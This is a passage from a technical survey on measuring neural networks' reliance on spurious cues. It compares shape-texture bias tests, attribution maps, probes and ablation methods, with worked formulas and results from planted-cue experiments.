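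The 42% figure weakens the comparison between people and networks more than it weakens the finding about networks. People may have missed the texture because they find it hard to ignore shape. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people still had a substantial shape bias when told to answer by texture. The networks named the texture often enough to show that they could recognize it.

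Kim and colleagues also object to restricting the labels. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, but the original test considered only those in the 16 categories. If a network scores "rabbit" highest and "cat" second, the test records "cat" because rabbits are not among the categories. With all labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average. With the restriction, these figures were 20% and 30%.

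Restricting the labels changes the absolute rates a lot, but it doesn't explain why ResNet-50 appears to prefer texture. Its texture preference (one minus the shape bias) was 0.78 with restricted labels and slightly over 0.8 with all labels.

For their own test, Kim and colleagues chose ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. They collected 300 pictures of each. They turned the shape pictures into white contours on a black background. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them to remove its shape. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

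The new score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all 1,000 labels. If that label has rank *r*_i for image *i*, the sensitivity over *N* images is

(1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*_i

A label counts as 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate one sensitivity for shape and another for texture, then divide the texture sensitivity by the sum of the two to get the texture preference.

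Measuring shape and texture sensitivity separately distinguishes changes that the old ratio mixed together. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape sensitivity of 0.56 and a texture sensitivity of 0.57. A version with modern training reached 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture, although its shape bias on the old images stayed at about 0.2. A version trained to withstand strong, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs had a shape bias of 0.74 on the old images, but it was worse than the standard network at recognizing both cues, with sensitivities of 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture.

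For the standard ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. (The two sensitivities above give 0.50.) They take this as support for the finding that the network does not depend strongly on texture. But each new image contains only one cue, so shape and texture never conflict. The score shows that ResNet-50 recognizes isolated shapes about as well as isolated textures. The network could still follow the texture whenever both cues are present, so the new score does not measure the same thing as the old one.

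The result also depends on the categories. The shapes and textures come from different kinds of object, and Kim and colleagues chose both for being distinctive. If they had picked harder textures or easier shapes, the same network could have shown a different preference.

They support the new test by comparing training methods. Four groups of methods that should encourage the use of shape all significantly increased shape preference on the new images. On the old images, only one group did, and another shifted significantly towards texture. This is useful evidence, though two of the groups contained just three networks each. The argument also assumes that the methods work as intended, which a test of this kind should help to establish.

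### Matching the strength of two suppressions

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) returned to suppression in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that a loss of accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a feature and on how much useful information the suppression destroys. If shuffling makes an image nearly unrecognizable and a filter barely changes it, the larger loss from shuffling is weak evidence that the network relies more on the feature shuffling suppresses.

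Burgert and colleagues had measured each operation's effect on fine detail and on edges, but these are different quantities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an image shifted sideways by five pixels. Its edge scores drop greatly because the edges no longer line up with the original ones, but the object is just as recognizable.

They therefore measured how well the 16 categories could still be told apart. To compute their index, they first recorded the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations in each colour channel, for the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. They then used the intact images to calculate up to 15 directions in this set of measurements that best separate the categories, and located both intact and suppressed images along them.

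Let **z**_i be the position of image *i*, **μ**_k the average position of the *n*_k images in category *k*, and **μ** the average of all images. The spread between and within categories is

S_B = Σ_k *n*_k |**μ**_k − **μ**|²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in k) |**z**_i − **μ**_k|²

The ratio J = S_B/S_W is large when the categories form tight and well-separated groups. The index is the proportion of this separability that the suppression removes:

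SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_intact

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 2 to 0.5, for example, the index is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and a smooth warping of the image, which they call grid distortion, to suppress shape. They applied each at many strengths and compared the networks' remaining accuracy at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. On this measure, the networks relied more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had concluded.

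### Where the reversal came from

Jiang and colleagues replaced both operations as well as the index, and their unmatched results already suggested reliance on texture. At one representative setting, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Three of the other convolutional networks also lost more under blur. Only EfficientNet lost more under warping, keeping 75% of its accuracy under blur and 73% under warping, so it is the only network for which matching clearly changed which operation did more damage.

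The next table combines both studies' results for ResNet-50. The middle columns give the share of fine detail and edge structure that remained, each averaged over two measurements.

| Operation | Fine detail left | Edge structure left | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid (Burgert and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Edge-preserving filter (Burgert and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80% |
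| Warping (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.12 | 72% |
| Blur (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 64% |

The network kept far more of its accuracy after warping than after shuffling, even though warping preserved less of the edge structure. This confirms that the edge scores are a poor measure of how much a suppression damages recognition.

The table also suggests that replacing the shuffling mattered most. ResNet-50 still seems to rely more on shape when we compare blur with shuffling, but more on texture when we compare blur with warping. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used differently trained copies of ResNet-50, and modern training alone raised accuracy under shuffling from 28% to 62%.

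Jiang and colleagues also tested five vision transformers. At the representative settings, the transformers kept about 84% of their accuracy on average under either blur or warping, while the convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping. With matched strengths, the transformers did better across most of the range for blur, but their advantage under warping was clear only when the damage was severe. The architecture may not be the only reason for the transformers' advantage, because they included CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images.

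Jiang and colleagues also used brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs. They fitted linear models to predict the brain's responses from a network's activations, then gave the network blurred or warped versions of the photographs. The predictions got worse for both kinds of network, but less so for transformers. The target was always the response to the original photograph, so this shows that the activations used for prediction changed less in transformers, but not whether those activations represented shape or texture.

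### Whether a handcrafted index can settle the question

It helps to use an index that doesn't depend on any of the tested networks. If Jiang and colleagues had measured separability with a ResNet-50's activations, any reliance on texture in that network would have made texture suppression look more destructive, and the matching would have hidden the reliance they wanted to measure.

But the fixed, handcrafted features record patterns in set regions of the image, so warping can lower separability by moving parts of an object from one region to another. If the networks easily tolerate such movements, the index exaggerates the damage from warping. Matching would then pair a mild warp with a more harmful blur, which would make the networks appear to rely on texture. The features may also miss damage to complex shapes that only a trained network can recognize, which would have the opposite effect.

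The ratio J also ignores changes that affect all distances equally. If blur halved every image's distance from the overall average, both S_B and S_W would fall to a quarter and the index would be zero. The categories would be just as separable in principle, but a network trained on sharp images might classify the blurred ones less accurately because the signal is weaker.

Another problem is that Jiang and colleagues measured J_intact on the same 800 intact images they used to calculate the separating directions, after reducing each image to as many as 512 numbers. With so many numbers, some directions will separate the categories by chance. If all 512 were random noise, J would still be about 1.9 on the images used for the calculation, but only about 0.02 on new images. Part of the index may therefore reflect how far an operation moves images from their original positions, whether or not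 it destroys information about their category. Calculating the directions on one set of images and measuring separability on another would remove this problem.

Jiang and colleagues tried three other measures of separability and found broadly similar trends. This reduces the concern about the formula, but doesn't address the concern about the choice of features. They say that their conclusion depends on the operations, networks, images and features they used.

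Comparing the network with people doesn't give a clear answer either. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people lost 24% of their accuracy when local shape was suppressed, and the standard ResNet-50 lost 72%. When texture was suppressed, people lost 2% and the network lost 20%. The gap between the network and people is therefore larger for local shape if measured in percentage points (48, against 18 for texture), but larger for texture if measured as a ratio (about ten times the human loss, against about three times for local shape).

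A more direct way to measure how much usable information remains in the suppressed images would be to train new networks on them and test those networks on new images suppressed in the same way. Similar accuracy on blurred and warped images would mean that the two operations leave similar amounts of usable information, but only for the kind of network trained. This would avoid the usual objection to retraining because the original network would still be the one under test.

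### What remains of the disagreement

The difference between preference and reliance can explain much of the disagreement between Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues. The two groups also draw the line between texture and local shape differently. Kim and colleagues measure a third property, how well a network recognizes each cue by itself, so their 0.49 and the original 0.77 could both be correct.

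The original images exaggerated ResNet-50's preference for texture, since fading the background was enough to turn a strong preference for texture into a roughly even split between texture and shape. Even then, ResNet-50 favoured shape less than the other networks that Tartaglini and colleagues tested. The evidence supports the claim that ResNet-50 follows texture more than people do, but doesn't establish how much more.

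The disagreement between Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues is different, because both groups measured reliance. Their answers differ mainly because they used different operations to suppress texture and shape, and nobody has put the strengths of those operations on a reliable common scale. Until someone does, "ResNet-50 relies more on texture than on shape" has no clear meaning unless the claim includes how each cue was suppressed.

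The same applies to any claim that a network now relies more on a core feature than on a spurious cue. Removing a small background region and heavily blurring the object would make almost any network appear to rely on the object. A conflict test has the same problem, because even a network that uses both features will follow a clear core feature over a faint cue.

Full replacement is easier to test because it requires the cue to have no influence at all, so researchers don't need to match suppression of the cue with suppression of the core feature. They can suppress the cue in the same way, at several strengths, for the network being tested, a network known to use the cue and a network trained without it. If the tested network changes no more than the one trained without the cue, while the one known to use it changes clearly, that is evidence against residual reliance, regardless of exactly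 how much information was removed.

The networks still have to tolerate the operation's side effects equally well. In the grid-line control by Burgert and colleagues, ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 on images with only the 8 × 8 lines, compared with 0.54 for the standard ResNet-50.

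## What attribution maps and probes can show

Researchers have to know what a cue is before they can suppress or reverse it. Attribution methods and probes can help them find candidates by identifying parts of the input or internal components worth testing. Neither measures how much a network still relies on a cue, because an attribution map can highlight a region that doesn't affect the output, and a probe can detect information that the network stores but never uses.

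### How attribution methods score an input

The simplest attribution method uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value. Gradients describe only tiny changes, so they can be close to zero even where a larger edit would change the output substantially.

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline **b**, such as a black image, to the actual input **x**. The score of part *i* is

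A_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(**b** + t(**x** − **b**))/∂x_i dt

where *f* is the output and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to *f*(**x**) − *f*(**b**), so they account for the whole difference in output, but they depend on the choice of baseline.

*Occlusion* hides one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. LIME hides many random sets of words and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words remain visible. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions.

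Some researchers read a transformer's attention weights as an attribution map. The weights show which positions an attention head took information from, but not whether that information affected the predicted label, since later layers can leave it unused or cancel it out.

The methods can disagree even about a very simple network. Suppose a picture contains a bird and two patches of water, and *c*, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are 1 if the bird, the first patch and the second patch are present and 0 if they are absent. The margin is

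m = 3c + 2(s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂)

The water adds 2 to the margin whether there is one patch or two. The scores below are for an input with everything present and a baseline with everything absent.

| Method | Bird | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Occluding one part at a time | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Removing all the water would lower the margin by 2, but the first two methods miss this effect because each patch makes the other redundant. The gradient for the first patch is 2(1 − *s*₂), which is zero when the second patch is fully present. Integrated gradients also includes points on the path where the second patch is only partly present and the gradient is positive.

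Integrated gradients can also mislead when the effects of different patches cancel. If the margin were 3c + 2s₁ − 2s₂, the two water patches would score 2 and −2. Many maps show only absolute values, so they would highlight both patches, even though removing all the water would leave the output unchanged.

Interactions between features cause a different error. Suppose water adds 2 to the margin only in pictures taken at sunset. Integrated gradients then gives 1 to the water and 1 to the sunset, even though removing either would lower the margin by 2. In daytime pictures the water scores zero, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that the network ignores water.

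A cue can also be too spread out to notice on an attribution map. Suppose 200 water pixels together add 2 to the margin and 20 bird pixels together add 3. Each water pixel then scores 0.01 and each bird pixel 0.15, so the water supplies 40% of the margin but its pixels are 15 times fainter on the map. A reader could easily miss the signs of the hospital in the chest X-rays for the same reason, since they appeared in most regions of the image.

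### Cues planted in text

Researchers can check an attribution method by planting a cue, confirming that the network uses it, and seeing whether the method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with film reviews and online comments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They added invented words to copies of some training examples and set the labels according to those words. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, that word determined the label only if a second invented word was also present. In a third, the label depended on the order of two words.

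Researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Both were right on at least 99.7% of new examples containing the invented words that served as the cue, while networks trained without the cue scored 50%. The invented words must therefore have determined the answers.

The next table gives the results for short film reviews. For the one-word cue, the figure is how often the method ranked that word first. For the other two cues, it is the average share of the method's two top-ranked words that belonged to the cue.

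| Method | Network | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| | LSTM | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| | LSTM | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | BERT | 71% | 58% | 71% |
| | LSTM | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | BERT | 98% | 88% | 77% |
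| | LSTM | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on two-word cues. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, and results also depended on how Bastings and colleagues reduced the gradients for that list to one score. Scoring words by the overall size of the gradient found BERT's one-word cue 99% of the time, but scoring them by the average found it only 41% to 43% of the time, probably because positive and negative values cancelled out.

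The conditions were favourable because the cue completely determined the label wherever it appeared. A cue with only a small remaining influence would be harder to find. The experiment also tested only networks that used the cue, so it doesn't show how often the methods would highlight a cue that a network ignores.

### Cues planted in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for such false alarms in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. In networks that ignored the cues, less than 10% of predictions switched.

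They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. The table gives the similarity scores for the hospital tag, where a score of 1 means the two maps are identical. The first number in each cell is for networks that relied on the tag and the second is for networks that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
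| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (a filtered gradient) | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. The plain gradient on dogs gave a higher score for the network that ignored the tag. All the methods were poor at detecting reliance on the blurred background.

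Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw different kinds of explanation or only the predictions. Among people who hadn't been warned about possible cues, classifiers that relied on a cue got a median rating of 3 from those who saw the maps and 4 from those who saw only predictions. Warning people didn't lower the median rating from those who saw the maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may reveal cues that nobody suspected.

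A more recent experiment suggests why maps highlight cues that a network ignores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first group of networks used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on test images with the same correlation to 0.79 when the watermark carried no information.

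All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been informative in training. The area's average importance was consistently slightly higher for networks that had learned to use the watermark, but the difference was far too small to judge a network from a few maps.

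Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image. They tested this by reversing the brightness coding, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels. The networks classified about as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermark's area less importance with the watermark than without it.

The maps also failed to highlight the absence of a watermark, which the first group of networks could use as a cue. In their training data, a missing watermark indicated a cat as reliably as a watermark indicated a dog. But in images without a watermark, the maps gave only about average importance to the area where it would have been.

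### Comparing many maps

Comparing maps across a whole dataset can reduce reliance on individual maps. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar LRP maps. In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset were red. The maps for zeros formed two groups, one for images the network recognized by colour and one for images it recognized by shape.

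On harder tasks, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with data in which very few examples broke the correlation. This makes it less useful for measuring how much a network still relies on a cue, because the strong correlations that encourage a network to keep the cue also leave few such examples.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. It planted five cues, four of which the classifiers learned to use. The method clearly identified three of the four and described the fourth, wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms, but five cues are too few to estimate an error rate.

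*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares attribution maps from three networks. The first is the network under test. The second learns to predict the suspected cue, such as a person's sex, and the third learns the original task from data in which cue and label are roughly balanced. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each map, and takes each region's median rank over all the images.

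Let **R**_T, **R**_S and **R**_B be the resulting rankings for the tested network, the cue predictor and the balanced network. OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts **R**_T from **R**_B, and another that predicts **R**_S from **R**_B. The errors of these predictions, **e**_T and **e**_S, are the parts of the two rankings that the balanced network doesn't explain. The main score is their correlation:

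ρ = corr(**e**_T, **e**_S)

A high value means that the tested network gives more importance than the balanced network does to the regions that are important to the cue predictor. The method works only if the images are aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or body in every image.

For ResNet-50 classifiers trained on data with only 50 conflict inputs in 10,000, the score was about 0.96 for hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the cue, and about 0.9 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex as the cue. As Achara and colleagues added conflict inputs, accuracy in the worst group rose and the score fell. When conflict inputs made up 40% of the training data, the score was negative for CelebA and close to zero for the X-rays, so no single value means "no reliance". The score is also a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the values being ranked, so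 it can't show how much the cue affects the output.

The regions OSCAR found were still useful candidates for a further test. Achara and colleagues reduced or reversed the weight of regions linked to gender inside the CelebA network and increased the weight of those linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged 21.1% when they shifted the same weights to the wrong places. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the network's computation, although it doesn't isolate the cue's effect. On the X-rays, where the cue seems to be more spread out, one network's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% and another's fell slightly.

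### What a probe can prove

If a probe recovers the cue from new examples, the activations contain information about the cue in a form the probe can read, provided the probe isn't using the core feature instead. If cue and label agree in 90% of the examples, a probe that reads only the core feature will appear to recover the cue with 90% accuracy. Researchers can avoid this with balanced data or, as Delzer and Bender recommend, by comparing examples that all have the same label.

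Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the cue, as the small network with the retrained last layer illustrates. Achara and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to recover gender or sex from the last hidden layer of real image classifiers. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, the probe's AUC was 0.982 after training on the heavily biased data and 0.972 after training on the more balanced data, although worst-group accuracy was much higher with the more balanced data. For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.924 and 0.909. A different network on the same X-rays showed a larger drop, from 0.877 to 0.758, so a probe's AUC sometimes falls along with reliance on the cue but isn't a dependable sign of it.

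A probe's failure to recover the cue is also hard to interpret. Suppose a network represents water by giving two neurons the same sign and land by giving them opposite signs, with all four combinations equally common. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the background. Logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, only adds up weighted activations, so it can do no better than chance here. A probe that multiplied the two activations would be right every time, and the network's later layers might be able to do the same. A probe may also fail because it had too few training examples or read the wrong layer. More flexible probes can recover the cue in more cases, but they may compute it from other information in the activations in a way that the network never does.

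### From stored information to use

*Concept activation vectors* bring probes closer to measuring use. Researchers find the direction **v** in activation space that separates inputs with the cue from inputs without it. They then calculate

S = ∇f(**a**) · **v**

where **a** is the network's activations and ∇*f*(**a**) is the gradient of the output with respect to them. S is the rate at which the output changes when the activations move slightly in the cue's direction. It is zero if the later layers ignore that direction.

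When Adebayo and colleagues applied a method of this kind, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but it detected reliance on the blur less reliably. Only this kind of explanation led people to reject the dog classifiers that relied on a cue, and only after they were warned about possible cues. The method therefore helps to check whether a network relies on a suspected cue, provided the direction **v** is accurate. If **v** also points partly along the core feature, S will be nonzero even in a network that ignores the cue.

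Other measures describe how separately a network stores the cue and the core feature. The *neuron spurious score*, proposed in 2025, estimates how much each neuron depends on the cue. In tests, convolutional networks and vision transformers separated cues from other features only partly, and the degree of separation varied with the architecture. This matters for ablation because switching off a neuron that carries both the cue and the core feature would damage both.

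Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, compares the directions of two probes, one for the label and one for the cue. If their weights are **w**_c and **w**_s, the *entanglement* is

E = |**w**_c · **w**_s| / (|**w**_c| |**w**_s|)

The measure is 0 when the directions for the cue and the label are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. The idea is that a cue does more harm when the network represents it in the same direction as the label.

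Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to tell positive from negative film reviews. One planted cue was capitalization, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews had this cue, Llama's accuracy on reviews without it was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training with no cue. Gemma's accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 91.8%. The test reviews lacked the cue but did not contradict it, and Llama did no better on them than guessing. Llama was therefore not using the core feature at all, which is a more basic problem than residual reliance on the cue.

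The other cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" for positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. Probes recovered it almost perfectly, but the final entanglement was below 0.01 for both models, whereas with capitalization it was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. Singh then trained models on 10,000 examples with a penalty on entanglement.

| Cue in 99% of the training data | Model | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
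|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The accuracies are again for reviews without the cue. The penalty helped only where entanglement was high, as Singh had expected. On MultiNLI, where the cue was the number of words the two sentences shared, the penalty also raised both models' accuracy. All four gains were exactly 10.0 percentage points, a surprising coincidence, so the result needs independent replication.

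A model can rely on the cue even when entanglement is low. Without the penalty, Llama was still 14.0 points more accurate on reviews with a matching speaker prefix than on reviews with no prefix. In the small network that kept its cue, separate neurons carry the cue and the core feature, so the two probes would point in perpendicular directions and the entanglement would be zero. Flipping the cue still changes that network's margin.

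## Ablating the components that carry the cue

Unlike an attribution map or a probe, an ablation changes the network's computation, so it can test whether a component passes the cue on to the output. The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the component, what they replace it with and what they compare the change to.

### From a list of candidates to a controlled result

To find components that may carry the cue, researchers start with pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue. They run the network on one input, replace one component's activation with its activation from the other, and record the change in the margin, called the component's *indirect effect*. They then rank the components by the size of this effect. Large models have too many components to test one by one, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the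 gradient of the margin. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that these estimates were accurate for most components but too low in the earliest layers.

Different shortcuts can also list different components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two shortcuts on six tasks in five language models. Of the heads and blocks of neurons that either method listed for a task, only 23% were on both lists. The lists that a single method produced for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

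The next step is to ablate the candidates on inputs that were not used in the search. The top component out of several hundred probably ranks first partly by luck, so its measured effect on the search inputs will tend to be larger than its true effect.

Researchers should then ablate many random sets of the same size, since removing almost anything does some damage. A second comparison uses random sets with the same number of components from each layer as the candidates, because damage to an early layer disturbs all later layers. A set of early components can therefore have a large effect without carrying the cue.

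### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a network classifies film reviews, and one attention head responds to actors' names. The head adds 3 to the score for "positive" when the review names an actor associated with positive reviews in training, and 1 when it names an actor associated with negative ones. Later layers always subtract 2, so the net effect of a name is +1 or −1. The table shows how five interventions on the head change the score if the two kinds of actor are equally common.

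| Intervention | Replacement for the head's output | Change with the "positive" actor | Change with the "negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Mean ablation | Average over a reference dataset, here 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Resample ablation | Output on a randomly chosen input, 3 or 1 | 0 or −2 | 0 or +2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss, here about 2 | −1 | +1 |
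| Activation patching | Output on the same review with the other actor | −2 | +2 |

**Zero ablation** treats an output of zero as "no information", but this head normally adds 2 whatever the name, so zeroing its output pushes every review towards "negative". *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a related problem. All components add to the same running total, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training.

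**Mean ablation** assumes that the average carries no information about the input being tested. If nine in ten reference reviews named the "positive" actor, the average would be 2.8, and the ablated head would still push every review towards "positive" by 0.8. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out a further problem with taking a separate average for each word position. If only one text in the dataset reaches the last position, the average there is that text's own activation.

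**Resample ablation** replaces a component's activations with ones the network really produces on another input. But that input may carry the opposite cue, in which case some of the measured change comes from adding wrong information. Researchers need to average over many draws of the other input.

**Optimal ablation** replaces a component's output with the constant that increases the loss least. No constant could avoid the remaining increase, so it is a cautious estimate of how much the component matters. The method assumes that the loss reflects the behaviour of interest.

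**Activation patching** replaces the cue with an opposing one, so its effect here is twice that of mean ablation. It requires paired inputs that differ only in the cue, and any fault in the edit affects the result.

### The effect has to depend on the cue

A drop in accuracy after an ablation shows that the component had some effect, but doesn't show that it carried the cue. To show that, the change must be larger on inputs that contain the cue, or differ between inputs whose cues point in opposite directions. In the table, zero ablation changes the score by −3 for one actor and −1 for the other. The difference is −2, the same as for mean ablation, because the side effect was equal for both actors and cancels out.

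Researchers can summarize the result as the share of the cue's effect that the ablation removes, 1 − E₁/E₀, where E₀ is the difference in score between the two versions of a review before the ablation and E₁ is the difference afterwards. This share would also be 100% if the ablation damaged the network so badly that it gave every review the same score. The network must therefore still perform the core task, which researchers can check on inputs without the cue.

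Comparing with random components doesn't replace this test. Li and Subramani found that, for most tasks, ablating the components on the task's list did more harm than ablating the same number of random components of the same types. But ablating the components on *another* task's list did almost as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for one search method and 5.4 for the other. The lists mostly contained blocks of neurons that many tasks need.

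Lists of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but varied from one example to the next. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example also mattered for at least half of the examples. For whole heads and blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the method. A search among neurons may therefore find the ones that carry a cue in some inputs but miss those that carry it in others.

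In a more extreme example, Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) switched off attention heads that had appeared in a small language model's lists for mathematics after it was trained to reason. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Switching off heads from its list for trivia questions reduced the mathematics score to zero.

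### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue in film reviews and traced how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, processed it. They shortened each review to two sentences. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of a "Good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "Bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They then tested the model on new reviews, running each one with its original name, with the Good actor's name and with the Bad actor's name. The table gives the average accuracy of four models trained with different pairs of actors.

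| Review | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A contrary name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points in positive reviews and 36.5 in negative ones, or 33 points on average. The models had also learned to judge sentiment, since they got 77% of the original reviews right. When the names appeared in 1% of training reviews, models misclassified almost every negative review that named the Good actor.

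To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that controls which later components receive the copied activation. They took 200 positive reviews containing the Bad actor and made a copy of each, replacing the actor's name with a random one of the same length and gender. They ran the model on both sets and stored the activations from the copies. Then they ran the original reviews again, inserted one stored activation at a time, and measured how much the difference between the two labels' logits changed.

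Only a few attention heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The strongest, head 2 in layer 11, attended more to the planted name than to random names. A second round of patching traced the input to these heads mainly to the first layer's block of neurons, although many later blocks also contributed. Apparently, the early neurons retrieve something about the actor, and the late heads carry it to the position where the model produces its answer.

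Eshuijs and colleagues checked this account by trying to recreate the cue's effect. They gave the model reviews with a random name and patched in the Bad actor's activations along the path they had found, from the first block of neurons to the late heads and then to the output.

| Review | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with patched path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
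| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The path reproduced 57% of the drop in positive reviews and 69% of the rise in negative ones, so it is enough to produce most of the effect.

They also switched off the late heads. A contrary name then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the model could still do the core task. The next table shows how far each planted name moved accuracy from its level with the original name.

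| Name and review | Effect before | Effect with the heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actor, positive review | −19.6 points | −0.8 |
| Bad actor, negative review | +16.2 | +1.7 |
| Good actor, positive review | +15.2 | +7.2 |
| Good actor, negative review | −40.9 | −11.3 |

### Where the rest of the effect lies

For the Bad actor, the patched path reproduced only 57% of the name's effect in positive reviews, yet switching off the late heads removed 96% of it. Most of the remaining 43% probably also passes through the late heads, but reaches them from the later blocks of neurons, which the patched path left out.

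Almost all the influence that remains after the ablation comes from the Good actor, and it may pass through other heads. For one pair of actors, Eshuijs and colleagues searched for heads once with the Bad actor in positive reviews and once with the Good actor in negative ones. The two searches shared none of their three strongest heads. A search that uses only one value of the cue can therefore miss components that carry another value.

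Weaker cues may also be harder to locate. Only a few components responded to the planted names when they were common in training, but when they were rare, the effect was spread over more components, and the most important head responded almost the same way to the planted name as to a random one. This is a problem for tests of residual reliance, which often look for a weak influence.

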